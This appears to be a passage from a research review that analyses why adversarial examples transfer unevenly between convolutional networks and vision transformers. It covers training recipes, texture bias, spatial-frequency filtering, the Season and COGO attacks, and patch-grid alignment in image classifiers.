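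In all twelve comparisons, adversarial examples made on a transformer reduced a ResNet's accuracy more than examples made on a ResNet reduced a transformer's. The average drops were 1.4 points for ResNets and 0.5 for transformers. When the models were trained on ImageNet alone, the drops were 1.5 and 0.8 points, so the direction of the asymmetry does not depend on giving transformers more data. It also does not depend on using larger transformers, since the ResNet had more parameters in three of the four pairings. With FGSM, however, there was one tie and one small reversal.

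These differences are tiny because the budget was a single brightness level, one sixteenth of the usual limit of 16/255. One point is ten images in 1,000, and the largest fall in any PGD comparison was 2.5 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reasonably concluded that perturbations of this size hardly transfer between the families. Their results support the direction of the asymmetry with matched data, but they cannot show how large it would be at the usual limit.

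Input resolution may matter as much as pretraining. In the grid from Mahmood and colleagues, the asymmetry between ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 was 25 points for the 224-pixel version of the transformer and only 4 points for the 512-pixel version, which has the same basic design. One likely cause is that shrinking a 512-pixel image for a 224-pixel target averages neighbouring pixel values, which would weaken a finely tuned perturbation.

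### Matching the training recipe

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared small convolutional networks with large transformers and had trained the two differently. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet. Each model kept its own optimizer, and DeiT-S also kept three of its usual kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images) because it overfits without them. The two models reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

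Attacking each model directly tests whether transformers are harder to fool, but it does not test transfer. In one such test, a group of strong attacks called AutoAttack left DeiT-S with 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 17.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.001. At a budget of 4/255, both fell to zero.

Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. Under a 100-step PGD attack, DeiT-S kept 40.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 32.3%. The difference came from the activation function, which a network applies to the output of each unit. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU, ResNet-50 also kept 40.3%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.01 points of DeiT-S's.

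Augmentation had a similar effect against a different attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. Under it, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with random distortions and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, it kept 52.4%.

An apparent advantage of transformers can therefore come from a component or training method that convolutional networks could adopt. This weakens the argument that self-attention makes transformers harder targets. It leaves open whether switching to GELU or CutMix would also reduce transfer between ResNets and transformers in either direction.

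A training recipe that suits both architectures equally well may not exist. In adversarial training, the standard recipe for convolutional networks cut DeiT-S's accuracy on unaltered images by 6.6 points, and the transformer's optimizer made ResNet-50's training collapse. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticized Bai and colleagues for holding DeiT back with shorter training and less augmentation. They also warned against matching models by parameter count. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image and is more accurate.

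Pinto and colleagues instead compared strong models from each family, trained with their normal recipes and all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The convolutional networks included ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. Neither family was consistently better. For example, on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, the largest ConvNeXt was 61.1% accurate, while the transformers Swin-L and ViT-L/16 were 59.5% and 47.1% accurate.

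Those tests covered unusual images and the reliability of the models' confidence, but not adversarial attacks of either kind. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) likewise found that redesigned convolutional networks could outperform transformers on unusual images, where Bai and colleagues had found transformers ahead. This dispute bears on whether transformers are more robust in general but reveals little about transfer, since a model can handle sketches or strange backgrounds well and still share weaknesses with the attacker's source model.

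### Training the source on adversarial examples

Adversarial training can also turn a convolutional network into a much better source. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), tested this with targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label. They made examples on versions of ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes, measured by the L2 norm, where zero means standard training. They ran a strengthened attack for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images. The table gives success rates in percent for their most effective loss function.

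| Robustness of the ResNet-50 source | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional. CLIP is a transformer-based model that learned to match pictures with captions instead of learning ImageNet's labels.

Slight robustness raised the success rate on ViT more than eightfold without changing the source's architecture. Raising the robustness from 0.1 to 1 added little to the success rate on ViT, more than doubled it on CLIP, and lowered it on the convolutional networks. Springer and colleagues did not use a transformer as a source, so their results cover only one direction of transfer. They do show that adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 transfer poorly to ViT partly because of how ResNet-50 is trained.

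A simple calculation suggests why. Let g be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the image, and h the gradient of the target's loss. If the target's loss is roughly linear over the budget, a one-step attack on the source changes it by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,h_i$$

Each pixel value where g and h have the same sign raises the target's loss, and each value where the signs differ lowers it. If the source relies mostly on patterns that the target ignores, the signs agree about half the time and the sum is close to zero.

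Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that a tiny change can erase or imitate. Many such patterns are useful to one network but irrelevant to another, so those that remain are more likely to matter to other networks too. Springer and colleagues suggest that too much robustness hurts transfer because the source no longer uses fragile patterns that ordinary targets still use. They also tried to make the target's internal features, not just its label, match those of a different image. This worked well across many targets with slightly robust sources, but not with standard ones.

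Awad and colleagues tested how adversarial training affects transfer in both directions. They trained 36 architectures on adversarial examples with a budget of 2/255, then selected four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The target accuracies below, in percent, are averages of their results by family, and lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

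| Source family to target family | Both standard | Robust source, standard target | Standard source, robust target | Both robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| Transformer to transformer | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| Transformer to convolutional | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |

"Robust" here means adversarially trained. (The paper's text gives 11.95% for transformer to transformer when both are robust, but the 6.9% in its full results agrees with the overall average.)

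With standard training, the asymmetry was in the usual direction. The transformer kept 52.4% accuracy on adversarial examples from convolutional networks, while the convolutional networks kept 41.1% on examples from the transformer. When the sources were robust and the targets had standard training, the two figures were almost equal. When both were robust, the asymmetry reversed, and examples from convolutional networks did more damage to the transformer than examples from the transformer did to convolutional networks.

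Correcting for clean error makes the change slightly larger. When a study reports accuracy, the corrected transfer rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy on unaltered images. With standard training, this rate is about 37% from convolutional networks to the transformer and 47% in the opposite direction. The corresponding rates are about 59% and 56% when only the source models are robust, and 72% and 63% when all the models are.

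The transformer source was tiny and there was only one transformer target, so none of these differences is a good estimate for the two families in general. The change with robust training is more informative, because the same architectures appear in every column. Robustly training the convolutional sources lowered the transformer target's accuracy under their attacks by almost 18 points. Robustly training the transformer source lowered the convolutional targets' accuracy by only 7 points, and made its attacks less effective against the standard transformer. The adversarial training also used different optimizers, schedules and image preparation for each family, so the larger gain for convolutional sources may not come from architecture alone.

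To explain the stronger transfer, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced a DenseNet's predictions. For a picture of an ostrich, the standard version relied on feathers and patches of background, while the robust version relied more on the head, body and legs. They argue that disrupting parts of the object affects many models. A few maps are suggestive evidence at best. The argument also applies to source models from either family, so it does not explain why the convolutional ones gained more.

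### What is left for architecture

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared the effects of training and architecture on a common scale. They collected 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, excluding models with extra training data or unusual input sizes. For each pair, they ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on images that both models classified correctly, averaged the transfer rates in the two directions, and took the logarithm. They did the same for copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S that differed only in training. The typical transfer rates, converted back from logarithms, were as follows.

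| Difference between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimizer settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime | 26% | 31% |

A training regime here includes the augmentation and the kind of labels, if any. Across all 69 architectures, the typical rate was 15%.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that architecture separates models more than training does. They also found that network type, such as convolutional or transformer, predicted transfer better than any of the other twelve design features they examined. Both findings support the view that the gap between families does not come from accuracy or extra data. But adversarial examples transferred less than half as well between two ResNet-50s trained differently as between two trained the same way. The 69 models also differed partly in training, so some of the further fall to 15% may not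 be due to architecture. Averaging the two directions also hides any asymmetry.

The evidence that architecture causes the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes the asymmetry. Clean error and random image choice cannot account for the asymmetry's usual direction, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found with matched pretraining data and mostly larger ResNets. But the size of the asymmetry changes with resolution and pretraining, and Awad and colleagues reversed its direction by changing the training while keeping the architectures fixed. To isolate architecture's effect, researchers would need to train several networks from each family with the same data, augmentation and activation function, and measure transfer in both directions at a perturbation size of 16/255. Bai and colleagues built a pair of models nearly suited to this test, but they only attacked each model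 directly and did not measure transfer between them.

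## Texture bias and spatial frequency as an explanation

Many papers explain uneven transfer by the kind of visual detail each family learns to use. The argument has four parts:

1. Convolutional networks classify images largely by local texture, such as fur or bark.
2. The gradient of their loss is therefore strongest in fine detail, and so are the perturbations that follow it.
3. Transformers respond less to fine detail, so these perturbations mostly miss them.
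4. Perturbations made on transformers contain more coarse structure, which convolutional networks also use, so they fool both families.

Shao and colleagues used a version of this argument to explain why adversarial examples made on transformers transferred better in their tests. They assumed that fine, noise-like patterns are specific to one model. If so, an attack on a model that ignores such patterns would have to rely on features that other models share.

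The argument seems lopsided enough to explain the directional asymmetry as well as the cross-family gap, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. Let g and h again be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss. Suppose an attack moves the image a distance ρ straight along g, and the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance. The target's loss then changes by

$$\rho\,\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|} = \rho\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

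where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If one gradient is mostly fine detail and the other mostly coarse, cos θ is small and transfer is poor. But the angle is the same whichever model is the source. The transformer's perturbation has more coarse structure, but the convolutional network's loss responds less to coarse structure, and these two effects cancel. Only ‖h‖, the steepness of the target's loss, differs between the two directions.

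Under these assumptions, a mismatch in spatial detail explains the gap, but the asymmetry arises only if convolutional networks have steeper losses, which make them easier targets. Real attacks keep only the sign of each gradient component and take several steps over a curved loss, so the cancellation is approximate.

### Do convolutional networks rely on texture?

The best-known evidence of texture bias comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Their shape score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks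 scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Changing the training data can reverse this preference without changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, and the retrained network's shape score was 81%. It was more robust than the standard network to almost every distortion they tried, but less robust to blurring. Blurring removes the sharp edges of an object's outline as well as its texture. A network can therefore prefer shape and still depend on fine detail, so evidence about texture bias is only indirect evidence about which perturbations will transfer.

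Recent work has also found problems with the test. The repainted images have texture all over the background, while the shape occupies only part of the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that masking the background texture raised models' shape scores, although the shapes had not changed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that convolutional networks recognized very little in these images, naming the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when they could choose from all their usual labels. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 in the original test and 0.49 with clearer images that each showed only one cue.

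In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that largely preserves edges, and disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each model kept.

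| Model | Texture smoothed | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 91.0 | 60.6 |
| ViT | 92.1 | 63.6 |
| DeiT | 92.6 | 73.0 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so comparing them helps separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Modern training brought ResNet-50 almost level with ViT when local shape was disrupted, and closed more than half the gap when texture was smoothed. Some of the improvement may arise only because modern recipes randomly change the training images in ways that resemble the test's edits. Burgert and colleagues did not measure transfer, but their results suggest that a ResNet trained with a modern recipe would be a fairer comparison for a transformer than the basic ResNets in many tables of transfer results.

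Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) objected in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that these edits may not destroy equal amounts of useful information, so a model could lose more accuracy from shuffled pieces simply because shuffling destroys more information. They estimated this loss of information without using the models, by measuring how well a fixed set of simple image features still separated the categories after each edit. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with a grid distortion, which bends shapes, at similar levels of loss.

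All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under distortion, so the texture bias reappeared. Vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both edits. Whether convolutional networks rely more on texture or on shape depends on the test, but both studies found that transformers usually lose less accuracy when fine detail is removed. In Jiang and colleagues' results, this could be part of a general robustness to altered images, since transformers also did better under distortion.

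A preference for shape is also unlikely to explain why adversarial training makes convolutional networks better sources of transferable adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. On the original conflict images, adversarial training appeared to increase the preference for shape more than methods designed for that purpose did, but on the clearer images it had no significant effect.

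### Filtering an attack by frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually is mostly low frequency, while film grain, hair and sharp edges contain high frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures this by rewriting an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image x that is N pixels wide and high, the strength of each pattern is

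$$X_{u,v} = c_u c_v \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_{m,n}\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)u}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)v}{2N}$$

Here u and v are the numbers of half-waves that fit into the image vertically and horizontally, and c_u and c_v are scaling constants. The transform produces as many coefficients as there are pixels, and its inverse recovers the image exactly. A filter sets some coefficients to zero before the inverse transform.

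Benz and colleagues similarly filtered photographs that had no adversarial perturbations. As they removed more high frequencies, convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than transformers. The ResNet-50 pretrained on hashtagged photographs started out more accurate than ViT-L/16 but fell below it under heavy filtering. When they removed low frequencies instead, the transformers lost accuracy fastest. This supports the idea that the two families use different frequencies to classify images, though an attack depends on how the models respond when those frequencies change.

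Shao and colleagues tested that more directly by filtering the perturbation. They ran 40 steps of PGD against each model, took the difference between the adversarial example and the original image, and kept only some of its frequencies:

$$x_{freq} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^{adv}-x)\odot M\big)+x$$

IDCT is the inverse transform, and the mask M multiplies each coefficient by 1 or 0. The low-frequency mask kept a 32 by 32 square of the 224 by 224 grid, and the high-frequency mask kept a 192 by 192 square. The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 out of 255. ResNet50-32x4d is a variant of ResNet-50.

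| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

The high-frequency part of the attack left ViT-B/16 with ten times the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d, while the low-frequency part lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount. Transformers are therefore less sensitive to fine detail, as the argument requires, but the high-frequency part alone still lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 42 points, twice as much as the low-frequency part alone.

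The masks make the two columns hard to compare, however, so it is safer to compare models within a column. The low-frequency square holds 2% of the coefficients and the high-frequency square holds 73%, so high-frequency perturbations could change far more of the coefficients.

Another problem is that most of the perturbation was filtered out after PGD had optimized it, so the result is weak evidence of how well an attack restricted to low frequencies could do. Raising the budget tenfold, to 0.1, only reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy under the low-frequency part from 55.8% to 49.6%, and ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. An attack optimized within the low-frequency band would probably have made much better use of the larger budget.

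The experiment attacked each model with a perturbation made on that same model, so it cannot show which part of a ResNet's perturbation fails on a transformer, or which part of a transformer's perturbation succeeds on a ResNet. To find out, researchers would need to filter the examples and test them on the other model family.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also studied direct attacks, but they added higher frequencies gradually instead of using two fixed bands. They made adversarial examples from CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then filtered the whole altered image. With only low frequencies, convolutional networks were about as accurate on adversarial examples as on unaltered images. As higher frequencies were added, their accuracy on adversarial examples of CIFAR-10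 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, accuracy on adversarial and unaltered images already differed by 10 to 20 points with low frequencies alone.

They then repeated the test on adversarially trained convolutional networks. Changes to middle and high frequencies were most damaging to the standard ResNet-18, while changes to low and middle frequencies were most damaging to the adversarially trained one, much as in the transformers. Examples made on adversarially trained networks also changed the low and middle frequencies more. Adversarial training can therefore shift an attack towards coarser detail without a change in architecture.

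This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that attacks generated on slightly robust ResNet-50s transferred much better to ViT. Coarser perturbations could be the reason, but adversarial training also changes other features, and Chen and colleagues did not test transfer.

### Splitting a convolutional network's gradient

In *Season*, Wang and colleagues measured the frequency content of the gradients. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy was 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, so high frequencies made up about 64% of the energy in ResNet-50's gradient and 47% in ViT-B/16's. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the transformer's gradient is split almost evenly between high and low frequencies. Because only one model from each family was measured, the difference could also come from training rather than architecture.

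They designed Season to stop fine detail from dominating attacks made on convolutional networks. At each step, it blurs the gradient g with a Gaussian kernel K and treats what the blur removes as the fine part:

$$g^L = K * g,\qquad g^H = g-g^L$$

The kernel is five pixels wide with a standard deviation of one pixel, so the "low-frequency" part still includes patterns that repeat about every six pixels. "Low frequency" therefore covers much finer detail with this kernel than with the mask Shao and colleagues used, which kept only patterns that repeat every 14 pixels or more.

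Season scales the two parts to a similar size and gives each its own momentum and its own signed steps. In an ordinary attack, the larger part usually decides the sign at each pixel, and in a ResNet that is often the fine part. Separate steps give coarse structure a more equal share of the perturbation. Season also reduces the weight of fine detail outside the least important 15% of pixels, which are mostly background. Finally, it removes any overlap between the accumulated fine perturbation δ^H and the coarse perturbation δ^L:

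$$\hat\delta^H = \delta^H-\frac{\langle\delta^H,\delta^L\rangle}{\|\delta^L\|_2^2+\xi}\,\delta^L$$

The constant ξ only prevents division by zero. The attack then adds the two perturbations and clips the result to the budget.

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the source, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps and 5,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They did not check whether the target models also classified these images correctly, so the transfer rates include mistakes the targets make without any attack. They applied Season to eight existing attacks. MI, which uses momentum, and TI, which blurs the gradient before each step, are the most useful for testing the frequency argument. The table gives transfer rates in percent. Swin-T is a transformer that computes attention within small windows.

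| Attack | ResNet-101 | GoogLeNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 90.4 | 67.7 | 29.3 | 45.7 |
| TI | 75.2 | 53.3 | 29.3 | 31.6 |
| Season with MI | 93.2 | 71.5 | 34.8 | 49.4 |
| Season with TI | 93.0 | 73.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |

Blurring the gradient, as TI does, did not improve transfer to either transformer, as it should have if fine detail were the main obstacle. The transfer rate to ViT-B/16 stayed at 29.3%, and the rate to Swin-T fell by 14 percentage points. An attack that keeps only the gradient's signs uses its full perturbation budget with or without blurring, so TI replaces fine changes with coarser ones of the same size. The error on clean images is the same for both attacks, so it cannot have hidden an improvement.

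This test supports part of the argument. Blurring cut transfer to the five convolutional targets by 9 to 15 points, so that transfer clearly depended on fine detail, while transfer to ViT-B/16 did not fall. But the coarse part of ResNet-50's gradient worked no better on ViT-B/16 than the unblurred gradient did. Two models that both respond to coarse structure can respond to different coarse structures. Blurring also reduced transfer to Swin-T, as it did for the convolutional networks, so insensitivity to fine detail may not hold for transformers in general.

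Adding Season to TI raised transfer to ViT-B/16 by 11 points. Season splits the gradient that TI has already blurred and strengthens the finer part, so the improvement came with more fine detail. Wang and colleagues interpret this as recovering useful texture that TI had suppressed. Their interpretation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the claim that fine detail from a ResNet mostly fails to affect transformers.

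Season raised the transfer rate by an average of 6.6 points across all eight attacks and eight targets. The average gain was 7.0 points on the five convolutional targets and 5.9 on the two transformers. Season therefore made examples from ResNet-50 more transferable but did not narrow the cross-family gap, even though several of the convolutional rates had little room left to rise.

A test of the individual components on 1,024 images gives the frequency argument more support. Splitting the gradient alone raised the momentum attack's transfer rate to ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% and left the rate to ResNet-101 almost unchanged. The improvement was selective, as expected if the frequency argument is right, but it closed only about 4 points of a 60-point difference. Removing the overlap between the two perturbations brought the rate on ViT-B/16 to 36.1%.

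Adding the background weighting to the split gradient raised transfer to ResNet-101 by 2.2 points, although the published equations imply that the weighting should have almost no effect. Season multiplies the fine gradient at each pixel by a fixed positive number, then keeps only the sign of the accumulated result. Multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign. The code may differ from the equations, or the gain may be partly noise.

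Season's benefit also depends on the source and the starting attack. In a second experiment with slightly smaller steps, its average gain over the momentum attack at 16/255 ranged from 1.1 points with DenseNet-121 as the source to 3.6 with VGG-19. ResNet-50's gain was 2.2 points, about half its gain in the main experiment. When Season was added to a strong attack that randomly resizes the image, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.9. If a general mismatch in frequency limited transfer, Season should have helped more.

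### Emphasizing coarse detail in attacks made on transformers

The argument also predicts that perturbations made on transformers should fool both families better when they emphasize coarse structure. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack based on this idea, called COGO, on 1,000 ImageNet images with four transformer-based sources and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

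COGO changes the image on which the source computes its gradient. It adds random noise, takes the DCT and enlarges each coefficient X according to its relative strength E:

$$X' = X\,(1+\gamma E)$$

The setting γ controls the amount of enlargement. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so the enlargement mainly strengthens coarse detail. COGO then applies a mask that adds more variety, converts the result back to an image and computes the gradient. A separate component weakens gradients that seem specific to the source model.

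The frequency component alone raised the average success rate from 46.6% to 72.6% on transformers and from 30.5% to 56.2% on convolutional networks. Gains of about 26 points in both families would be expected if both relied on coarse detail. However, this component also includes the noise and the mask, and varying the image at each step often improves transfer regardless of which frequencies change.

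A comparison with an earlier attack, GNS-HFA, suggests the choice of frequencies matters less than these gains imply. GNS-HFA also adds noise and uses the same mask, but it emphasizes high frequencies. In the full results, the complete COGO attack beat GNS-HFA by an average of 7.2 points on other transformers and 3.5 on ordinary convolutional networks. The two attacks also adjust gradients differently, so even these smaller margins may not come from frequency alone.

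Gao and colleagues did not use convolutional networks as sources, so their results cannot show whether emphasizing coarse detail would reduce the asymmetry in transfer. Emphasizing it only for transformer sources would tend to increase the asymmetry, because it strengthens the sources that already transfer better across families.

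## Patch tokens and self-attention as an explanation

Spatial frequency leaves much of the cross-family gap unexplained. For example, blurring the gradients from ResNet-50 did not help its adversarial examples fool ViT-B/16. Another possible cause is the first layer of a vision transformer, which divides the image into a fixed grid of 16×16-pixel patches. A convolutional network has no such grid, so a perturbation made on one would align with the transformer's patches only by chance.

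### How the patch embedding works

The patch embedding is the layer that turns each square of the image into a patch token. It is a convolution whose filters are 16 pixels wide and move 16 pixels at a time (a stride of 16), so their positions never overlap. The 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values in square i form a vector x_i, and the layer computes

$$z_i = E x_i + b + p_i$$

Each row of E is one filter, b is a learned constant, and p_i is a learned vector for the square's position. A 224-pixel image gives 196 patch tokens.

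In ResNet-50, the first filters are 7 pixels wide and have a stride of 2, so they overlap heavily. When a pattern moves two pixels, the layer's outputs move one place and otherwise stay the same. The network averages over all positions near its end. Convolutional networks are therefore roughly shift-invariant, meaning that moving an object slightly usually leaves the label unchanged. But Ercan (2026) points out in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* that this invariance is not automatic in networks that shrink their grid of outputs.

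In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, moving a pattern two pixels changes which pixels fall in which patch, and so changes every token the pattern touches. Only a move by a multiple of 16 pixels gives another token exactly the same pixel values.

### What the grid does to a perturbation

The embedding is linear, so a perturbation δ changes token i by Eδ_i, whatever the image contains. To see why alignment matters, take one row of 16 pixels, a perturbation that repeats every 8 pixels, and a filter w with the same wavelength:

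$$\delta(x)=\epsilon\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi x}{8}+\varphi\right),\quad w(x)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi x}{8}\right),\quad \sum_{x=0}^{15} w(x)\,\delta(x)=8\epsilon\cos\varphi$$

The phase φ sets where the wave's peaks fall within the square. If they line up with the filter's peaks, φ is 0 and the response is 8ε. If they are two pixels off, φ is 90° and the response is zero in every square along the row. A convolutional network with the same filter and a stride of 2 would also apply it two pixels further along, where the response is back to full strength. Whatever the phase, at least one of the network's filter positions gives a response of 71% of the maximum or more.

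An attack on a convolutional network can place a wave-like perturbation almost anywhere, so the perturbation may not match a transformer's filters. If all 768 changes in a patch match the signs of a filter's weights, their effects add up. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √768, or 28, times smaller.

But real transformers have many filters, and one may respond to a wave that another does not. ViT-B/16 has 768 filters for the 768 values in each patch, so its embedding can preserve all the information. The perturbation is less likely to disappear than to change the tokens in ways that have little effect on later layers.

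A perturbation made on a vision transformer aligns with its patch grid, but a convolutional network may still respond to it. If the patches contain edges or textures, the convolutional network's small filters can detect them anywhere in the image, and the boundaries between patches add more edges. If each patch instead contains a faint pattern that matches only a 16-pixel filter, the small filters may barely respond.

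For small perturbations, this account has the same limitation as the frequency argument, because a mismatch hinders transfer equally in both directions. It can explain why adversarial examples transfer less well between the two families than within them, but the asymmetry needs another cause, such as convolutional networks being easier to fool.

### The stripe experiment

Benz and colleagues suggested that shift invariance is one reason convolutional networks are easier to fool, and illustrated the idea with a training set of two images. One had a vertical black stripe in the centre of a grey background, and the other had a horizontal stripe. They trained three small networks, each with 4.6 to 4.9 million parameters, to tell the images apart: a convolutional network, a vision transformer, and a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel. They used two attacks, C&W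 and DDN, to search for the smallest change to an image that would switch its predicted label. The last two columns give the size of that change as an L2 norm.

| Network | Appearance of the perturbation | C&W | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Stripes repeated across the image | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | One stripe in the centre | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| Vision transformer | Square blocks | 27.82 | 59.99 |

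Repetition helps the attacker if a network adds up a filter's responses at K separate positions. Putting a faint stripe at all K positions changes the sum K times as much as one stripe would, but the perturbation's L2 norm is only √K times as large. The attacker can therefore produce the same change in the sum with a perturbation whose L2 norm is √K times smaller. If this also happens in large networks, convolutional networks would be easier targets for examples from any source, which could produce the asymmetry.

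Two images are enough to show that an architecture can shape a perturbation. The stripes stayed in the centre throughout training, so the convolutional network could not have learned from the data to respond to stripes elsewhere. The repetition almost certainly comes from the network's architecture.

The sizes of the perturbations are weaker evidence. The C&W and DDN figures for the transformer differ by more than a factor of two, and since both attacks look for the smallest change, the lower figure is closer to the true minimum. It is only slightly above the figure for the fully connected network, which has no patches. The experiment therefore suggests more strongly that shift invariance makes convolutional networks easier to fool than that patches protect transformers. Benz and colleagues themselves called the link vague, and the experiment did not measure transfer or use photographs.

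Grid-shaped perturbations also appear in attacks on photographs, and they do fool convolutional networks. Benz and colleagues made universal perturbations, each a single pattern added to every image, with a budget of 10/255. Those made on transformers had visible tiles. ResNet-50 misclassified 37.2% of images when the pattern came from ViT-B/16, while ViT-B/16 misclassified 12.2% when the pattern came from ResNet-50. Correcting for errors on unperturbed images gives 32.5% and 3.2%, a larger asymmetry than the same two models showed when each image had its own perturbation.

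### Moving a perturbation off the grid

Moving a perturbation changes its alignment with the grid but not the strength of its frequencies. The grid explanation therefore predicts that a perturbation made on a transformer will lose much of its effect when moved by a few pixels and less when moved by exactly 16, whereas the frequency explanation predicts no such difference.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested this with adversarial patches, which are small image regions where the attacker can change each pixel by any amount. They trained each transformer and a ResNet of similar accuracy with the same recipe, fitted each adversarial patch to the transformer's grid, and then moved it without re-optimizing it. The table shows how often, in percent, the moved patch still fooled the model it was made on.

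| Patch width and shift, in pixels | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, moved by 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 16, moved by 16 | 29.2 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| 16, moved by 32 | 18.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 112, moved by 4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 112, moved by 16 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 34.5 | 5.8 |

Both transformers show the predicted pattern, which frequency cannot explain. A 16-pixel patch was over ten times as effective against DeiT-tiny when moved 16 pixels as when moved one. *Patch-Fool* (2022) similarly found that a patch made for the centre square of an image also worked on neighbouring squares, but poorly on distant ones.

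The ResNet results fit the explanation less well. If perturbations made on convolutional networks worked wherever they were placed, the ResNet patches should have survived being moved, but they failed at every distance. Misalignment within ResNet-50 probably didn't cause this, because its layers together shrink the image 32-fold, so a 32-pixel move brings them all back into line. The patches probably depended on the parts of the photograph around them.

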